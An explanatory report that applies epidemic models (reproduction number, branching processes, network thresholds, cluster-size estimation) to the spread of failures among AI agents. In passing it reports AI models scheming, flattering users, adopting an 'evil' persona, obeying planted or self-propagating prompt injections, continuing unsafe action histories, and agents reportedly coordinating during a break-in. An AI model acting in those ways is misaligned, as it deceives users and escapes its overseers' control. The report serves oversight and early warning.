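# Leading indicators that a contained AI failure is about to become widespread

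## What makes a failure contained or widespread?

A leading indicator is a quantity that changes before the event it warns of, early enough for someone to act. Here, that event is an AI failure spreading from a few agents to a large share of them. An agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, over many steps and with some freedom to choose those steps. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the agent plans how to make progress, acts, observes the outcome and repeats.

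Agents go wrong in recurring ways, which risk analysts call failure modes. Examples include inventing a fact and obeying an instruction that an attacker has hidden in a web page. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for the mechanism of a failure and distinguishes it from the risk, which also includes how likely the failure is and how much harm it does.

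A failure is contained when each occurrence leads, on average, to fewer than one more, so the total stays small. It is widespread when it affects a substantial share of the agents that could have it.

In October 2025 someone added 47 AI-written instruction files for coding agents to a public code repository. At least two of the files told agents to run react-codeshift, a package that did not exist; a language model had apparently merged the names of two real ones. People copied the files into their own projects, and by January 2026 the name appeared in 237 repositories, as the security researcher Eriksen found in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*. Eriksen registered the name before an attacker could, and then saw one to four downloads a day, apparently from agents following the instructions. No one was harmed. Eriksen calls the spread "viral, but shallow" because every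 copy came from a single commit and no major project adopted it. Whether the failure counts as contained depends on the comparison, since 237 repositories are a lot for an invented name but very few among all the repositories in which agents work. People also did most of the copying, so the case is better evidence that errors spread through shared files than that agents pass errors to one another.

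### Three routes to many failures

The first route is transmission, in which an affected agent passes the failure to another agent, which may pass it on again. Reid and colleagues (2025) give an invented example in which a factory's forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a bar chart as 105K. Each later agent then acts on the mistake before it: a purchasing agent orders material for 105,000 units, a planning agent rearranges the factory around the order, and a logistics agent books a fleet of trucks. A failure can also spread without agents communicating directly. In early 2023, users coaxed Microsoft's Bing Chat into an "evil" persona and posted the results online. The chatbot then picked up those posts as context in later conversations, which made the persona easier to bring out. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, describes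 this as a loop that nobody engineered.

A common cause can also make many agents fail at once, without the failure spreading from one to another. In 2025 OpenAI made its GPT-4o model more agreeable and withdrew the change a week later because many users found that the model flattered them and reinforced delusions. According to Trout and colleagues, three providers (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) hold about 80% of the market, so a flaw at one of them could quickly reach every application that runs on its models.

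Copies of one model also tend to fail at the same tasks. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) ran 18,000 missions in which one agent handed work to a second. When both agents ran the same model, both failed in 90% of the missions where at least one did. Some of that overlap could come from errors passed between them, because the second agent worked from the first one's output. But the link between their failures weakened significantly when the second agent ran a different model, which suggests that sharing a model is part of the cause.

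The third route is growth in the number of tasks. If one task in 10,000 goes wrong, a company that grows from one million tasks a month to five million will go from 100 failures a month to 500, even if its agents are as reliable as before. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) makes this point about deployed AI systems in general. Such growth raises the number of failures but doesn't change the share of agents affected. It belongs here because a raw count of failures doesn't show which of the three routes caused an increase.

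*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) searched the social network X for evidence of AI systems covertly pursuing goals their users did not want, or behaving in related ways. It counted 65 incidents in the month from 12 October 2025 and 319 in the month to 12 March 2026. That is a 4.9-fold rise, while posts on the subject rose 1.7-fold, so more discussion alone does not easily explain the increase. The study could not determine how much of the increase came from changes in how the models tend to behave, heavier use of agents or better reporting.

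Dated case records can help to separate the routes. Epidemiologists plot cases by the date on which illness began, and a short lesson from the CDC, the US public health agency, teaches three shapes:

- When people share a source briefly, such as a single meal, cases climb fast to a peak and then tail off, most of them within one incubation period (the time from exposure to illness).
- When the source persists, as contaminated peanut butter did in the United States in 2008, cases rise gradually and may level off.
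- When illness passes from person to person, the curve shows successively taller peaks, one incubation period apart.

A bad model update should produce the first shape if the provider withdraws it quickly and the second if it stays in place. The failures should also follow the model version and appear in agents that have had no contact with each other. Transmission between agents should produce waves, and each affected agent should have read the output of an earlier case. If failures rose only because use grew, the rise should disappear once the analyst divides failures by tasks or hours of use. The CDC warns that real curves rarely fit any of the shapes exactly, because waves overlap. Agents can read and answer within seconds, so daily counts would probably blur the waves together. A log of which agent read what would be much better evidence than the shape of a curve.

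Only transmission has an epidemic threshold. Each round of failures causes the next, so new failures multiply each round, growing in number only if the multiplier is above 1. With a common cause, the expected number of failures is the number of agents it reaches times the chance that each fails, so doubling the reach doubles the expected failures, and there is no threshold. Plain growth is proportional in the same way. Failures from a common cause can be just as sudden, but measuring the distance from an epidemic threshold would give no warning of them.

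Trout and colleagues list self-propagating prompt injections (planted instructions that make an agent pass them on) among correlated losses from a shared weakness. The agents do share a weakness, but the instructions also travel from agent to agent, so classifying them only by the shared weakness leaves out the threshold above which they become widespread.

### The reproduction number

The multiplier is the reproduction number, R: the average number of further agents, machines or people to which one affected case passes the failure. Delamater, Street and colleagues (2019), in *Complexity of the Basic Reproduction Number (R0)*, name the three quantities from which epidemiologists usually calculate it: how often people meet, how likely a meeting is to infect, and how long an infected person stays contagious. For agents the formula becomes:

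**R = contacts per day × adoption probability × days until correction**

A contact occurs whenever an agent takes in something an affected agent produced. The adoption probability is the chance that the exposed agent takes up the failure. Correction is anything that stops an affected agent from passing the failure on, whether the agent notices the error itself or an operator resets the agent.

Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) arrive at the same product in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*. They proposed their model after reports that OpenAI agents had coordinated through a message board during the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In their notation, R = *dq*, where *q* is the chance of adoption and *d* = λ/γ is the rate of passing the failure on divided by the rate of correction. Since 1/γ is the average time to correction, *d* is the average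 number of contacts an affected agent makes before it is corrected.

Suppose an affected agent has four contacts a day, one contact in ten leads to adoption, and correction takes two days. Then R = 4 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.8. If correction takes three days, R = 1.2. If both situations start with 100 cases, they develop as follows.

| New cases | R = 0.8 | R = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 |
| First generation | 80 | 120 |
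| Second generation | 64 | 144 |
| Third generation | 51 | 173 |

If each case causes an average of 0.8 new ones, the original 100 cases lead to about 400 more before the failure dies out. At an average of 1.2, the failure grows until it runs short of agents to affect or someone intervenes. One extra day of correction time is enough to raise the average from 0.8 to 1.2. With five starting cases instead of 100, the first generation would average four new cases at the lower rate and six at the higher, a difference that chance alone could easily produce.

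*Why the Spectral Radius?* explains that when R is 1, each case leads to one new case, so the outbreak neither grows nor shrinks. It also explains that R depends on how long people stay infectious. A highly infectious disease can have a low R if people recover quickly, and a weakly infectious one can have a high R if some people stay infectious for a very long time.

R has limits as a warning sign. It measures how many new cases each case causes on average, but not how quickly, so an R of 1.2 is compatible with a new generation every month or every minute. R also depends on the setting as well as on what is spreading. Delamater and colleagues cite a review that found values for measles from 3.7 to 203.3, depending on the setting. A failure that dies out among one company's agents could therefore keep spreading among another's, where agents exchange more files or operators respond more slowly.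 Even within one population, R changes as operators fix agents. Because R is an average, it can also mislead where a few agents have most of the contacts, since uneven networks can shift the point at which spread begins.

How often a failure starts is separate from how far it spreads. If an agent invents a forbidden shortcut once in a million decisions, a population that makes a million independent decisions has a 63% chance of inventing it at least once. Large populations will produce first cases almost whatever their developers do, and R determines how far the failure spreads from there.

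Wu and colleagues tested the adoption step with 20 simulated tasks. They used a model with weakened safeguards to write the start of an unsafe course of action, then gave that history to a second agent as if it were work in progress and told it to continue. Across four model set-ups, agents took the prohibited action in 0–5% of normal tasks and in 40–95% of tasks with the unsafe history. They took it 5 to 45 percentage points more often with the unsafe history than when asked outright for the same harmful act. The histories were artificial, and the experiment did not measure contact rates, correction times or R. If adoption in live systems were near 40%, an affected agent would need to reach only three others before correction for R to exceed 1.

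### How the properties of agents enter

Connectivity determines how many contacts a system has, including those through paths that nobody planned. Wu and colleagues showed that two supposedly separate software environments, launched by a common tool for running coding agents, could exchange data over a default network.

Autonomy, the degree to which an agent can decide on and carry out actions independently, affects both contacts and adoption. An agent that chooses its own steps may open channels its designers did not plan for. Approval checkpoints can reduce adoption, because a person can refuse a step that the agent picked up from elsewhere. More autonomy may not always raise R, since an agent could also use it to check what it reads.

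Persistent memory, the notes or files an agent keeps and rereads in later sessions, can make a failure last longer. In Wu and colleagues' model, the unsafe state is in the session's text and the AI's weights don't change, so a reset clears it. But a saved note can bring the unsafe state back the next day, and the failure then lasts until someone finds and deletes the note.

Agents with shared weights (the same trained parameters) tend to adopt the same failures. If an affected agent makes 20 contacts before correction, and one in 20 agents in a varied population is susceptible to a given failure, it passes the failure to one other agent on average, so R is 1. If all the agents run one model, they may all be susceptible, making R 20, or none may be, making R zero. The real effect will be less stark, because copies of a model still differ in their instructions and in the randomness of their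 output. But the average adoption rate over many kinds of failure could be reassuringly low even when one particular failure could spread to nearly every agent.

Because the factors multiply, small increases in each can produce a large increase in R. A failure with an R of 0.6 crosses the threshold of 1 if contacts, adoption and duration each rise by a fifth (0.6 × 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.04). Someone who tracked only one of the three might not notice anything unusual.

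### What a leading indicator must offer

A useful indicator has to give enough warning for people to respond. At R = 1.2, new cases take about 25 generations to grow from 100 to 10,000. That is 25 days if a generation lasts a day, and a little over four hours if it lasts ten minutes. Incident databases are far too slow for ten-minute generations and may be too slow for one-day generations. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a mean reporting delay of 170 days across 75 incidents with self-driving vehicles.

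An indicator must also raise few false alarms, which is hard when the event is rare. If one week in 100 preceded a real outbreak, and an indicator gave an alarm in nine out of ten such weeks and in 5% of quiet ones, only about 15% of its alarms would be real, and operators would soon learn to ignore them. Counts with no denominator are especially prone to false alarms. Abraham and colleagues point out that such counts mix the risk per use, the amount of use and people's readiness to report. They therefore reserve the label "rapid expansion" for incidents that grow faster than deployment. This rule excludes increases that merely reflect growing use, but a common cause could still make incidents grow faster than deployment.

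Finally, someone must be able to collect the data. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of publicly disclosed failures, warns that none of its counts estimate how often failures occur, since they depend on who publishes. Trout and colleagues say nobody systematically tracks the share of agents that depend on the same three providers, which agents interact, or the volume of traffic between them.

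Those three are structural indicators, which describe the conditions for spread. Operators can measure them before any failure has occurred, so they can give months of warning. But they are poor predictors of when an outbreak will happen, since a densely connected population of identical agents may run for years without one. Adoption tests like Wu and colleagues' are also structural indicators. Dynamic indicators, such as a rising number of new cases per case or lengthening chains of transmission, show that spread is already under way. They are more specific, but operators have only as much time to respond as the outbreak allows. A common-cause failure has no chain of transmission to observe, so any warning before the first cases has to come from structural indicators or from tests of the shared component before it reaches the agents.

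## Where does the threshold for spread lie?

A failure with an R above 1 can become widespread, but it may still die out by chance, which branching processes describe. R also depends on how contacts are arranged, so two populations with the same average number of contacts can lie on opposite sides of the threshold. Percolation theory describes this effect of the network.

### Why most single cases die out

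In a branching process, each case produces a random number of new cases, independently of the others. Victorian mathematicians used the idea to work out how often family names disappear.

Suppose p₀ is the chance that an affected agent passes the failure to nobody, p₁ the chance that it passes it to one other agent, and so on. Let q be the extinction probability, the chance that the whole line of cases descending from one original case eventually ends. If the first agent affects two others, both of their lines must end, and the chance of that is q × q. Adding up all the possibilities gives:

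**q = p₀ + p₁q + p₂q² + p₃q³ + …**

The value q = 1 always solves this equation, because the probabilities add up to 1. *A primer on the use of probability generating functions* (Miller, 2018) shows that a smaller solution exists only when R is above 1, and that the smaller solution is then the extinction probability. When R is 1 or less, extinction is certain, except in the artificial case where every agent affects exactly one other.

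One way to solve the equation is to start with q = 0, work out the right-hand side, put the result back in as the new q, and repeat until the number settles. After five rounds, for example, the result is the chance that the failure has died out by the fifth generation.

If an agent has many contacts and each has a small, independent chance of taking up the failure, the number of new cases it causes follows a Poisson distribution. The equation then becomes q = e^(R(q − 1)). At R = 1.2, successive rounds give 0.30, 0.43, 0.51, 0.55 and 0.58, and the value settles at 0.69. A single case therefore dies out 69% of the time even though R is above the threshold. Ten independent cases all die out only about 2% of the time (0.69^10).

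| R | One case dies out | Ten cases all die out | Share of agents affected if it takes off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 100% | 100% | – |
| 1.0 | 100% | 100% | – |
| 1.05 | 91% | 37% | 9% |
| 1.2 | 69% | 2% | 31% |
| 1.5 | 42% | 0.02% | 58% |
| 2.0 | 20% | under 0.001% | 80% |

The last column is for a large, evenly mixed population in which no agent catches the failure twice.

An incident that dies out is therefore weak evidence of safety. At R = 1.2, five separate incidents would all die out 15% of the time. An observer who notices only the surviving incidents will overestimate R, because the 42% still active in the fifth generation have six current cases on average, compared with 2.5 across all incidents.

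The extinction probability also depends on how evenly agents spread the failure. If one agent in ten passes it to 12 others and the rest pass it to nobody, R is still 1.2, but a single case now dies out 97% of the time and ten cases all die out 71% of the time. *Sensitivity analysis of epidemic forecasting and spreading on networks* (Boudreau, Thompson and colleagues, 2025) compares two real outbreaks: influenza in Italy in 2009, where R was about 1.3, and the coronavirus in China in 2020, where R was about 2.5. One case of influenza had a 37–42% chance of starting an epidemic, but one case of the coronavirus had only a 6–21% chance, because a few people caused most of the coronavirus infections. A failure that spreads mainly through a few very active agents could likewise appear and die out many times before it becomes widespread.

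### How the network sets the threshold

Percolation theory adds a map of who is in contact with whom to a simple branching process. Each agent is a node, and each contact is a link. The model keeps each link with probability T and deletes the others. T, the transmissibility, is the chance that an affected agent passes the failure across a given link before someone corrects it. The failure reaches every agent that still has a path to the first case.

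When T is low, the remaining links form many small clusters. Above a critical value of T, one cluster, called the giant component, holds a substantial share of all agents, however large the network is. A failure becomes widespread if it starts inside the giant component and otherwise stays small.

In 2002 Newman, in *The spread of epidemic disease on networks*, calculated the critical value for random networks:

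**critical T = ⟨k⟩ / (⟨k²⟩ − ⟨k⟩)**

Here k is an agent's degree (its number of contacts), ⟨k⟩ is the average degree, and ⟨k²⟩ is the average of the squared degrees. Squaring gives extra weight to hubs, the agents with far more contacts than most. The extra weight is needed because a failure travels along links, and an agent with 20 links is ten times as likely to be at the end of a randomly chosen link as an agent with two. The failure can then spread along any of that agent's k − 1 other links. For an agent reached this way, the average number of onward links is (⟨k²⟩ − ⟨k⟩)/⟨k⟩, and R is T times that number. Setting R to 1 gives the formula.

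Two example networks each have an average degree of 4. In the even network, every agent has four contacts. In the hub network, 90% of agents have two contacts and 10% have 22.

| | Even network | Hub network |
|---|---|---|
| ⟨k⟩ | 4 | 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 22 = 4 |
| ⟨k²⟩ | 16 | 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 484 = 52 |
| Critical T | 4/12 = 1/3 | 4/48 = 1/12 |
| R when T = 0.2 | 0.6 | 2.4 |

A failure that crosses one link in five dies out in the even network but can spread through the hub network. An operator who monitored only the average number of contacts would see no difference between the two networks.

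Newman tested the formula by simulating outbreaks on networks of 100,000 nodes. For one uneven network, the formula gave a critical T of 0.329 and the simulations gave 0.32. A model without a network, in which each case infected the same average number of others, gave a threshold of 0.558. Anyone using that model would have expected outbreaks to stay contained at levels of transmission well above the true threshold.

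Multiplying contacts per day by adoption probability and days until correction gives R only if most contacts are with new agents. An agent that sends 50 messages a day to the same four colleagues can affect at most four agents.

Newman treated the links as independent, which is not quite right when correction times vary, because an agent that goes uncorrected for a week is more likely to spread the failure to every one of its contacts. *Second look at the spread of epidemics on networks* finds that accounting for this leaves the threshold, the average outbreak size below it, and the final size of an epidemic unchanged. The chance that a given first case starts an epidemic does change, because it depends on how unevenly cases spread the failure.

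### Hubs and the largest eigenvalue

Some networks are so uneven that ⟨k²⟩ keeps growing as the network grows. In 2001 Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*, studied networks of this kind, in which a few nodes have enormous numbers of links. They used a model in which a node can catch the infection again after recovering. That fits an agent that someone resets but doesn't protect. For this model the threshold is:

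**β/δ = ⟨k⟩ / ⟨k²⟩**

β is the rate at which an affected agent passes the failure across one link, and δ is the rate of correction. If ⟨k²⟩ is infinite, the threshold is zero and any failure can persist, however poorly it spreads. Simulations with up to 8.5 million nodes agreed with this.

However, a failure can persist without becoming widespread. In their simulated network, the share of infected nodes is roughly 2e^(−1/(3β/δ)) when β/δ is small, which gives 7% at β/δ = 0.1 and 0.25% at 0.05. Such a failure would remain in a few agents indefinitely and could spread further if conditions changed. The zero threshold is also an idealisation. *Exact Markovian SIR and SIS epidemics on networks* (2014) points out that every finite network has a threshold above zero. Agents also can't have an unlimited number of contacts.

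These formulas use only the degrees. With a full map of contacts, an analyst can use a condition that takes account of who is linked to whom. Write the map as an adjacency matrix, a grid with one row and one column per agent, containing a 1 where two agents are in contact and a 0 elsewhere. The largest eigenvalue of this matrix, λ₁, is roughly the factor by which the number of possible transmission paths grows with each hop. *An Epidemic Threshold Set for Networks* (2026) gives the standard threshold:

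**β/δ = 1 / λ₁**

In the even network λ₁ is 4, so the threshold is 1/4. If the hub network's links are random, its λ₁ is about 52/4 = 13 and its threshold is about 1/13. These values differ slightly from Newman's 1/3 and 1/12 because T is a probability while β/δ is a ratio of rates, and because agents in this model can catch the failure more than once. *Got the Flu (or Mumps)?* (2010) extends the result to many models of spread, in which the network affects the threshold only through λ₁ and the type of infection contributes a constant.

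The eigenvalue condition is more reliable for ruling out spread than for predicting it, because a failure dies out quickly below 1/λ₁ but may also die out above it. *Thresholds for virus spread on networks* gives the example of a ring in which each node has two neighbours and nobody catches the infection twice. λ₁ is 2, which puts the threshold at 1/2, but the outbreak stays small at any transmission probability below 1 because one failed transmission in each direction stops it. Newman's formula correctly gives a critical T of 2/(4 − 2) = 1 for this ring.

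The guarantee also holds for one-way links, according to *Exact Markovian SIR and SIS epidemics on networks*. This matters because one agent often reads another's output but not vice versa. A bound in *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) implies that, among 10,000 agents, a failure spreading at half the guaranteed limit takes on average no more than about 20 times the mean correction time to disappear, even if it starts in every agent. At 90% of the limit, the bound rises to about 100 times. Operators who reset agents once a day could wait three months for such a failure to clear, even if R never exceeded 1.

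### When one source is not enough

These thresholds all apply to failures that an agent can pick up from a single source. If agents instead accept a false claim only after several others have repeated it, R can be close to zero until shortly before the failure becomes widespread.

In a model that Duncan Watts published in 2002, each person adopts a behaviour once a fraction φ of their contacts has adopted it. *Local cascades induced global contagion* explains his classification: people are "vulnerable" if one adopting contact is enough to convert them, which requires φ to be no more than 1/k, and "stable" if they need more. A single first case can set off a large cascade if the vulnerable people form a giant component of their own. *Contagion on complex networks with persuasion* gives the tipping condition, which looks like Newman's. A large cascade is possible when:

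**Σ k(k − 1) ρ(k) P(k) > ⟨k⟩**

P(k) is the share of agents with k contacts, ρ(k) is the chance that such an agent is vulnerable, and Σ sums over all values of k.

This condition reverses the order of the two networks above, making the even network the more dangerous one. Suppose agents adopt a failure once 20% of their contacts have it. In the even network, one contact in four is 25%, so every agent is vulnerable. Dividing the left side of the condition by the right gives a multiplier of 12/4 = 3, so a large cascade is possible. In the hub network, the agents with two contacts are vulnerable, but the hubs, which help the other kind of failure spread, resist this kind because one contact in 22 is under 5%. Their resistance lowers the multiplier to 1.8/4 = 0.45, so a single case can't start a large cascade.

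Extra contacts can also protect agents. If every agent in the even network had six contacts instead of four, one affected contact would be about 17% of the total, below the required 20%, and no agent would be vulnerable. But Watts found that cascades become rarer and larger as the number of contacts approaches the upper limit beyond which they can't spread. Almost every disturbance near that limit dies out, but occasionally an apparently similar one reaches nearly every agent.

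In *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, Centola and Macy (2007) distinguish between multiple exposures and multiple sources. If each exposure has a 10% chance of causing adoption, ten exposures together have a 65% chance, even if they all come from the same source. This is still a simple contagion, and the usual threshold applies. In a complex contagion, repeated exposure to one source isn't enough. An agent that rereads the same false note ten times has had ten exposures to a single source.

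Simple and complex contagions differ in which connections are dangerous. For a simple contagion, a few links between distant groups greatly speed up spread. Centola and Macy show that such links can hinder a complex contagion, because a lone link provides only one source. A complex contagion needs a wide bridge, meaning that several members of one group have contact with the same members of the next. Real adoption may not follow such a strict threshold. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) finds that long links speed up spread if people sometimes adopt before they reach their threshold. *A multi-type branching process method for modelling complex contagion on clustered networks* (2021) summarises Centola's later work on health behaviour, which found that the chance of adoption rose with each additional adopting contact, with no sharp cut-off.

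A small example shows why R gives no warning of a complex contagion. Suppose every agent reads the output of four randomly chosen agents each hour, and has the failure in the next hour only if at least two of those four had it. If a share x of agents is affected now, the share in the next hour is 6x² − 8x³ + 3x⁴. With 20% affected, this gives 18%, and the failure dies out. With 25% affected, it gives 26%, and the failure eventually reaches every agent. The tipping point is 23%. One affected agent among thousands leads to almost no new cases, so tests with single affected agents would give an R of about zero up to the tipping point. The useful indicator would be the share of agents already affected, or the number with at least two affected sources.

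We need experiments on networks of language models to learn which rule applies to AI agents, and the answer may vary between failures. In Wu and colleagues' tests, a single unsafe history was often enough, so at least some failures need only one source to spread.

### Gradual and abrupt transitions

Crossing a simple threshold has gradual effects. If R rises slowly to 1.05, a failure that takes off affects about 9% of agents, and at 1.2 it affects 31%. Below the threshold, the average cluster size is 1/(1 − R), so clusters grow as R rises, and their sizes can help to estimate how close the threshold is. This helps only if R changes slowly. A software update that gives every agent access to a shared message board could raise R from 0.7 to 2 in an afternoon.

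Other systems change abruptly even when the cause changes slowly. In the hourly reading example, the result switches from no agents to all of them when the starting share passes 23%. Systems that depend on each other can also change abruptly. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2009) models two networks in which nodes in one need nodes in the other to work. A 2010 paper with the same title gives the example of power stations and the computer servers that control them. When a station fails, the servers it supplies shut down, and so do other stations that rely on those servers. The failure can pass back and forth between stations and servers until more than half of the system has lost power.

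The simplest version has two random networks with an average degree of 4, in which each node needs one partner in the other network. If a share p of the pairs survives an initial accident, the share P that still works in the end solves P = p(1 − e^(−4P))². The term is squared because a pair must remain connected in both networks. After a loss of 35% of pairs, 46% still work. The working share falls to 31% as the loss approaches 39%, then drops abruptly to zero. A single network of the same kind would shrink smoothly and keep a giant component until it had lost 75% of its nodes.

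This model describes agents losing the ability to work rather than copying a bad behaviour. It would apply to a company whose agents need certain servers that other agents keep running. Buldyrev and colleagues found that a wide range of degrees, with some nodes acting as hubs, makes a single network more robust to random failures but interdependent networks more fragile. *Cascading Failures in Interdependent Networks with Multiple Supply-Demand Links and Functionality Thresholds* (2017) cites later work by Parshani and colleagues showing that the collapse becomes gradual again when the networks depend on each other less. The share of agents that can't work without a particular outside service is therefore worth measuring before anything goes wrong.

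In 2009 Achlioptas, D'Souza and Spencer reported what looked like an abrupt transition in a single network. They added links one at a time, choosing each from a pair of candidates. In the best-known version, the chosen link is the one that joins the smaller clusters. This delays the appearance of a giant cluster, and many medium-sized clusters build up. When these merge, the largest cluster seems to jump in size, and researchers named the effect "explosive percolation", as *Explosive percolation in graphs* (2011) recounts.

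The apparent jump turned out to be continuous. *"Explosive Percolation" Transition is Actually Continuous* (2010) calculated that, just above the threshold, the size of the largest cluster grows as the distance from the threshold to the power 0.0555. Riordan and Warnke (2011) then proved continuity in *Achlioptas process phase transitions are continuous*. But the power is so small that moving 10,000 times closer to the threshold shrinks the cluster by only 40%, compared with a factor of 10,000 in ordinary percolation on an even network. Continuity is therefore little reassurance for any network of realistic size, and *The Nature of Explosive Percolation Phase Transition* (2010) found that finite networks do behave as if there were a jump.

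A cautious operator could create these conditions by accident if it approved new connections between small groups of agents but refused those between large ones. The largest cluster would stay small for a long time, while the network filled with medium-sized clusters that a few more links would unite. The number and size of those clusters would be a better warning than the size of the largest one.

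### Where the assumptions fail

The network formulas assume that contacts stay fixed while the failure spreads. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* explains that this is a good approximation when contacts change much more slowly than the infection spreads. When contacts change much faster, their average pattern matters more than any single map. Agents may fall in between, since one can open a channel for a task and close it an hour later. A map of the morning's contacts could miss the path a failure takes that afternoon. It would also miss agents that read a shared file long after the affected agent wrote it.

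The assumption of random mixing can also fail. Boudreau and colleagues note that the percolation equations are exact only for treelike networks, in which an agent's contacts are connected to each other only through that agent. Teams of agents that all read each other's work don't meet this condition. Many transmissions within such a team reach agents that already have the failure, which slows a simple contagion. But the same overlap provides the several sources that a complex contagion needs. Mixing can also be uneven between groups. If 90% of agents belong to a group where R is 0.5, and 10% belong to a separate group where R is 1.5, the average R is 0.6, which is below the threshold of 1, but a failure can still spread widely in the smaller group.

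Newman showed that when the chance of transmission varies independently from link to link, the outbreak depends only on the average. Differences in susceptibility matter more when they are related to position in the network. If an operator makes a random 10% of the agents in the hub network immune, R falls only from 12T to 10.8T, but if it uses the same 10% on the hubs, R falls to 0.45T and no failure can spread even when every contact transmits it. Hubs are also less dangerous if they divide a fixed amount of influence among their contacts. Newman found that when transmissibility is inversely proportional to an agent's degree, an epidemic is impossible whatever the distribution of degrees. So the number of an agent's contacts overstates the danger if the agent can rarely influence any one of them.

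Finally, the basic models leave out adaptation. Boudreau and colleagues note that the branching process assumes the population doesn't react to the outbreak and the pathogen doesn't mutate. Operators do react, however. Isolating affected agents can lower R, but it can also raise R if their work goes to a few others that then become hubs. A failure can also change as agents rephrase it. Suppose a failure with an R of 0.8 starts 1,000 times, and each start leads to four further cases on average. If one transmission in 1,000 produces a variant with an R of 1.2, about four such variants will appear, each with a 31% chance of taking off. The chance that at least one takes off is roughly 70%, even though the original failure stays below the threshold.

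## What can small outbreaks reveal about distance from the threshold?

Contained failures affect more agents as R approaches 1, so an analyst with good records of enough contained failures can estimate R before any failure becomes widespread.

### From cluster size to R

A cluster is one original case together with all the cases that descend from it. Let m be the average cluster size. The original case counts as one. It causes R further cases on average, and each of those has m cases in its own line, counting itself. So:

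**m = 1 + Rm, which gives m = 1/(1 − R)**

**R = 1 − 1/m**

An average cluster of 1.25 cases implies an R of 0.2, an average of 2 implies 0.5, and an average of 10 implies 0.9.

R is also the share of cases that came from another case. Every cluster has exactly one original case, so 1/m is the share of cases that are original, and R is the rest. If 60 out of 100 affected agents picked up the failure from another affected agent, R is about 0.6.

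As R approaches 1, the size of the largest clusters rises much faster than the average size. A cluster usually becomes large by surviving for many generations, and each generation multiplies the expected number of current cases by R. If a cluster starts with one case, the expected number after 20 generations is 0.01 when R is 0.8 and 0.12 when R is 0.9. With a Poisson distribution of new cases, raising R from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the average cluster from 5 to 10 cases, but it raises the share of clusters that reach 100 cases twelvefold, from 0.14% to 1.7%. At R = 1, the share is 8%. Very large clusters are therefore a sensitive sign of a rising R, although a record of only 50 clusters may not contain one.

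### When a few agents do most of the spreading

In 2005 Lloyd-Smith and colleagues showed that individual differences in infectiousness make outbreaks rarer but more explosive. They described the number of new cases per case with a negative binomial distribution with mean R and dispersion parameter k. The variance is R + R²/k, so when k is small, a few cases cause most of the spread. When k is very large, the distribution is close to Poisson.

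The table compares two populations with an R of 0.8.

| | Even spread (very large k) | Uneven spread (k = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Cases that affect nobody else | 45% | 80% |
| Average cluster size | 5 | 5 |
| Clusters that reach 100 cases | 0.14% | 0.9% |

A k of 0.1 is realistic for some diseases. *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China* estimated k at about 0.1, which suggests that around 10% of infected people caused 80% of onward infections.

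Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith (2013), in *Inference of R0 and Transmission Heterogeneity from the Size Distribution*, showed how to estimate R and k together from cluster sizes. For any pair of values, branching-process theory gives the probability of each cluster size. The best estimate is the pair that maximizes the product of the probabilities of all the observed clusters. The estimate of R is always 1 − 1/m, where m is the mean cluster size, whatever k is. The estimate of k depends on the shape of the distribution. It is low when there are many single cases and a few large clusters, and high when there are many medium-sized clusters.

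Estimates from cluster sizes were checked against contact tracing using records of mpox (formerly monkeypox) from 1980 to 1984 in what is now the Democratic Republic of Congo. People there caught the virus from animals and sometimes passed it on, and field teams had traced who infected whom. Cluster sizes gave an R of 0.30 and a k of 0.36, while contact tracing gave 0.30 and 0.33. Cluster sizes estimated R as precisely as contact tracing did, but k less precisely, with a 90% interval of 0.16 to 1.47 compared with 0.19 to 0.64 for contact tracing.

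An analyst who ignores k will be overconfident in their estimate of R. With 100 clusters and a true R of 0.8, the 95% margin of error is roughly ±0.08 if spread is even, but ±0.24 if it is as uneven as a k of 0.1 implies. Ignoring k also causes false alarms. For the mpox values, Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith calculated that the largest of 100 clusters has a 95% chance of having fewer than 17 cases. A model with less variation between cases puts that limit at 10, so its users would investigate many ordinary clusters.

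### Measles in the United Kingdom and the United States

*Measles Outbreaks in a Population with Declining Vaccine Uptake* (Jansen, Stollenwerk and colleagues, 2003) applied the method to England and Wales. Uptake of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine had fallen there after 1998 because of claims about side effects, which researchers have since refuted. The paper assigned cases to the same outbreak if the people had been in contact.

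The analysis left out isolated cases, which the records covered poorly. Leaving them out raises the average outbreak size, m, so the analysis used R ≈ 1 − 2/m, which is exact when k = 1, instead of 1 − 1/m. The estimate of R rose from 0.47 in 1995–1998 (90% interval 0.36 to 0.55) to 0.82 in 1999–2002 (0.71 to 0.87). Without the adjustment, the estimates would have been about 0.74 and 0.91.

The distribution of outbreak sizes also suggested that R was close to 1. At R = 1, the chance that an outbreak reaches at least x cases is roughly proportional to 1/√x, and the later outbreaks came close to this pattern. Jansen and colleagues warned that measles might become endemic again, circulating continuously without new cases from abroad. In June 2008 the Health Protection Agency announced that this had happened. *Official warning* (Laurance, 2008) reported the agency's explanation that there were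 now enough unvaccinated children to sustain continuous spread.

That is about five years of warning. Anyone reading the vaccination statistics could already see that the risk was rising, but cluster sizes added an estimate of how close the threshold was. Measles was a favourable case for the method, because R rose over years from a known cause and doctors recognise the disease easily.

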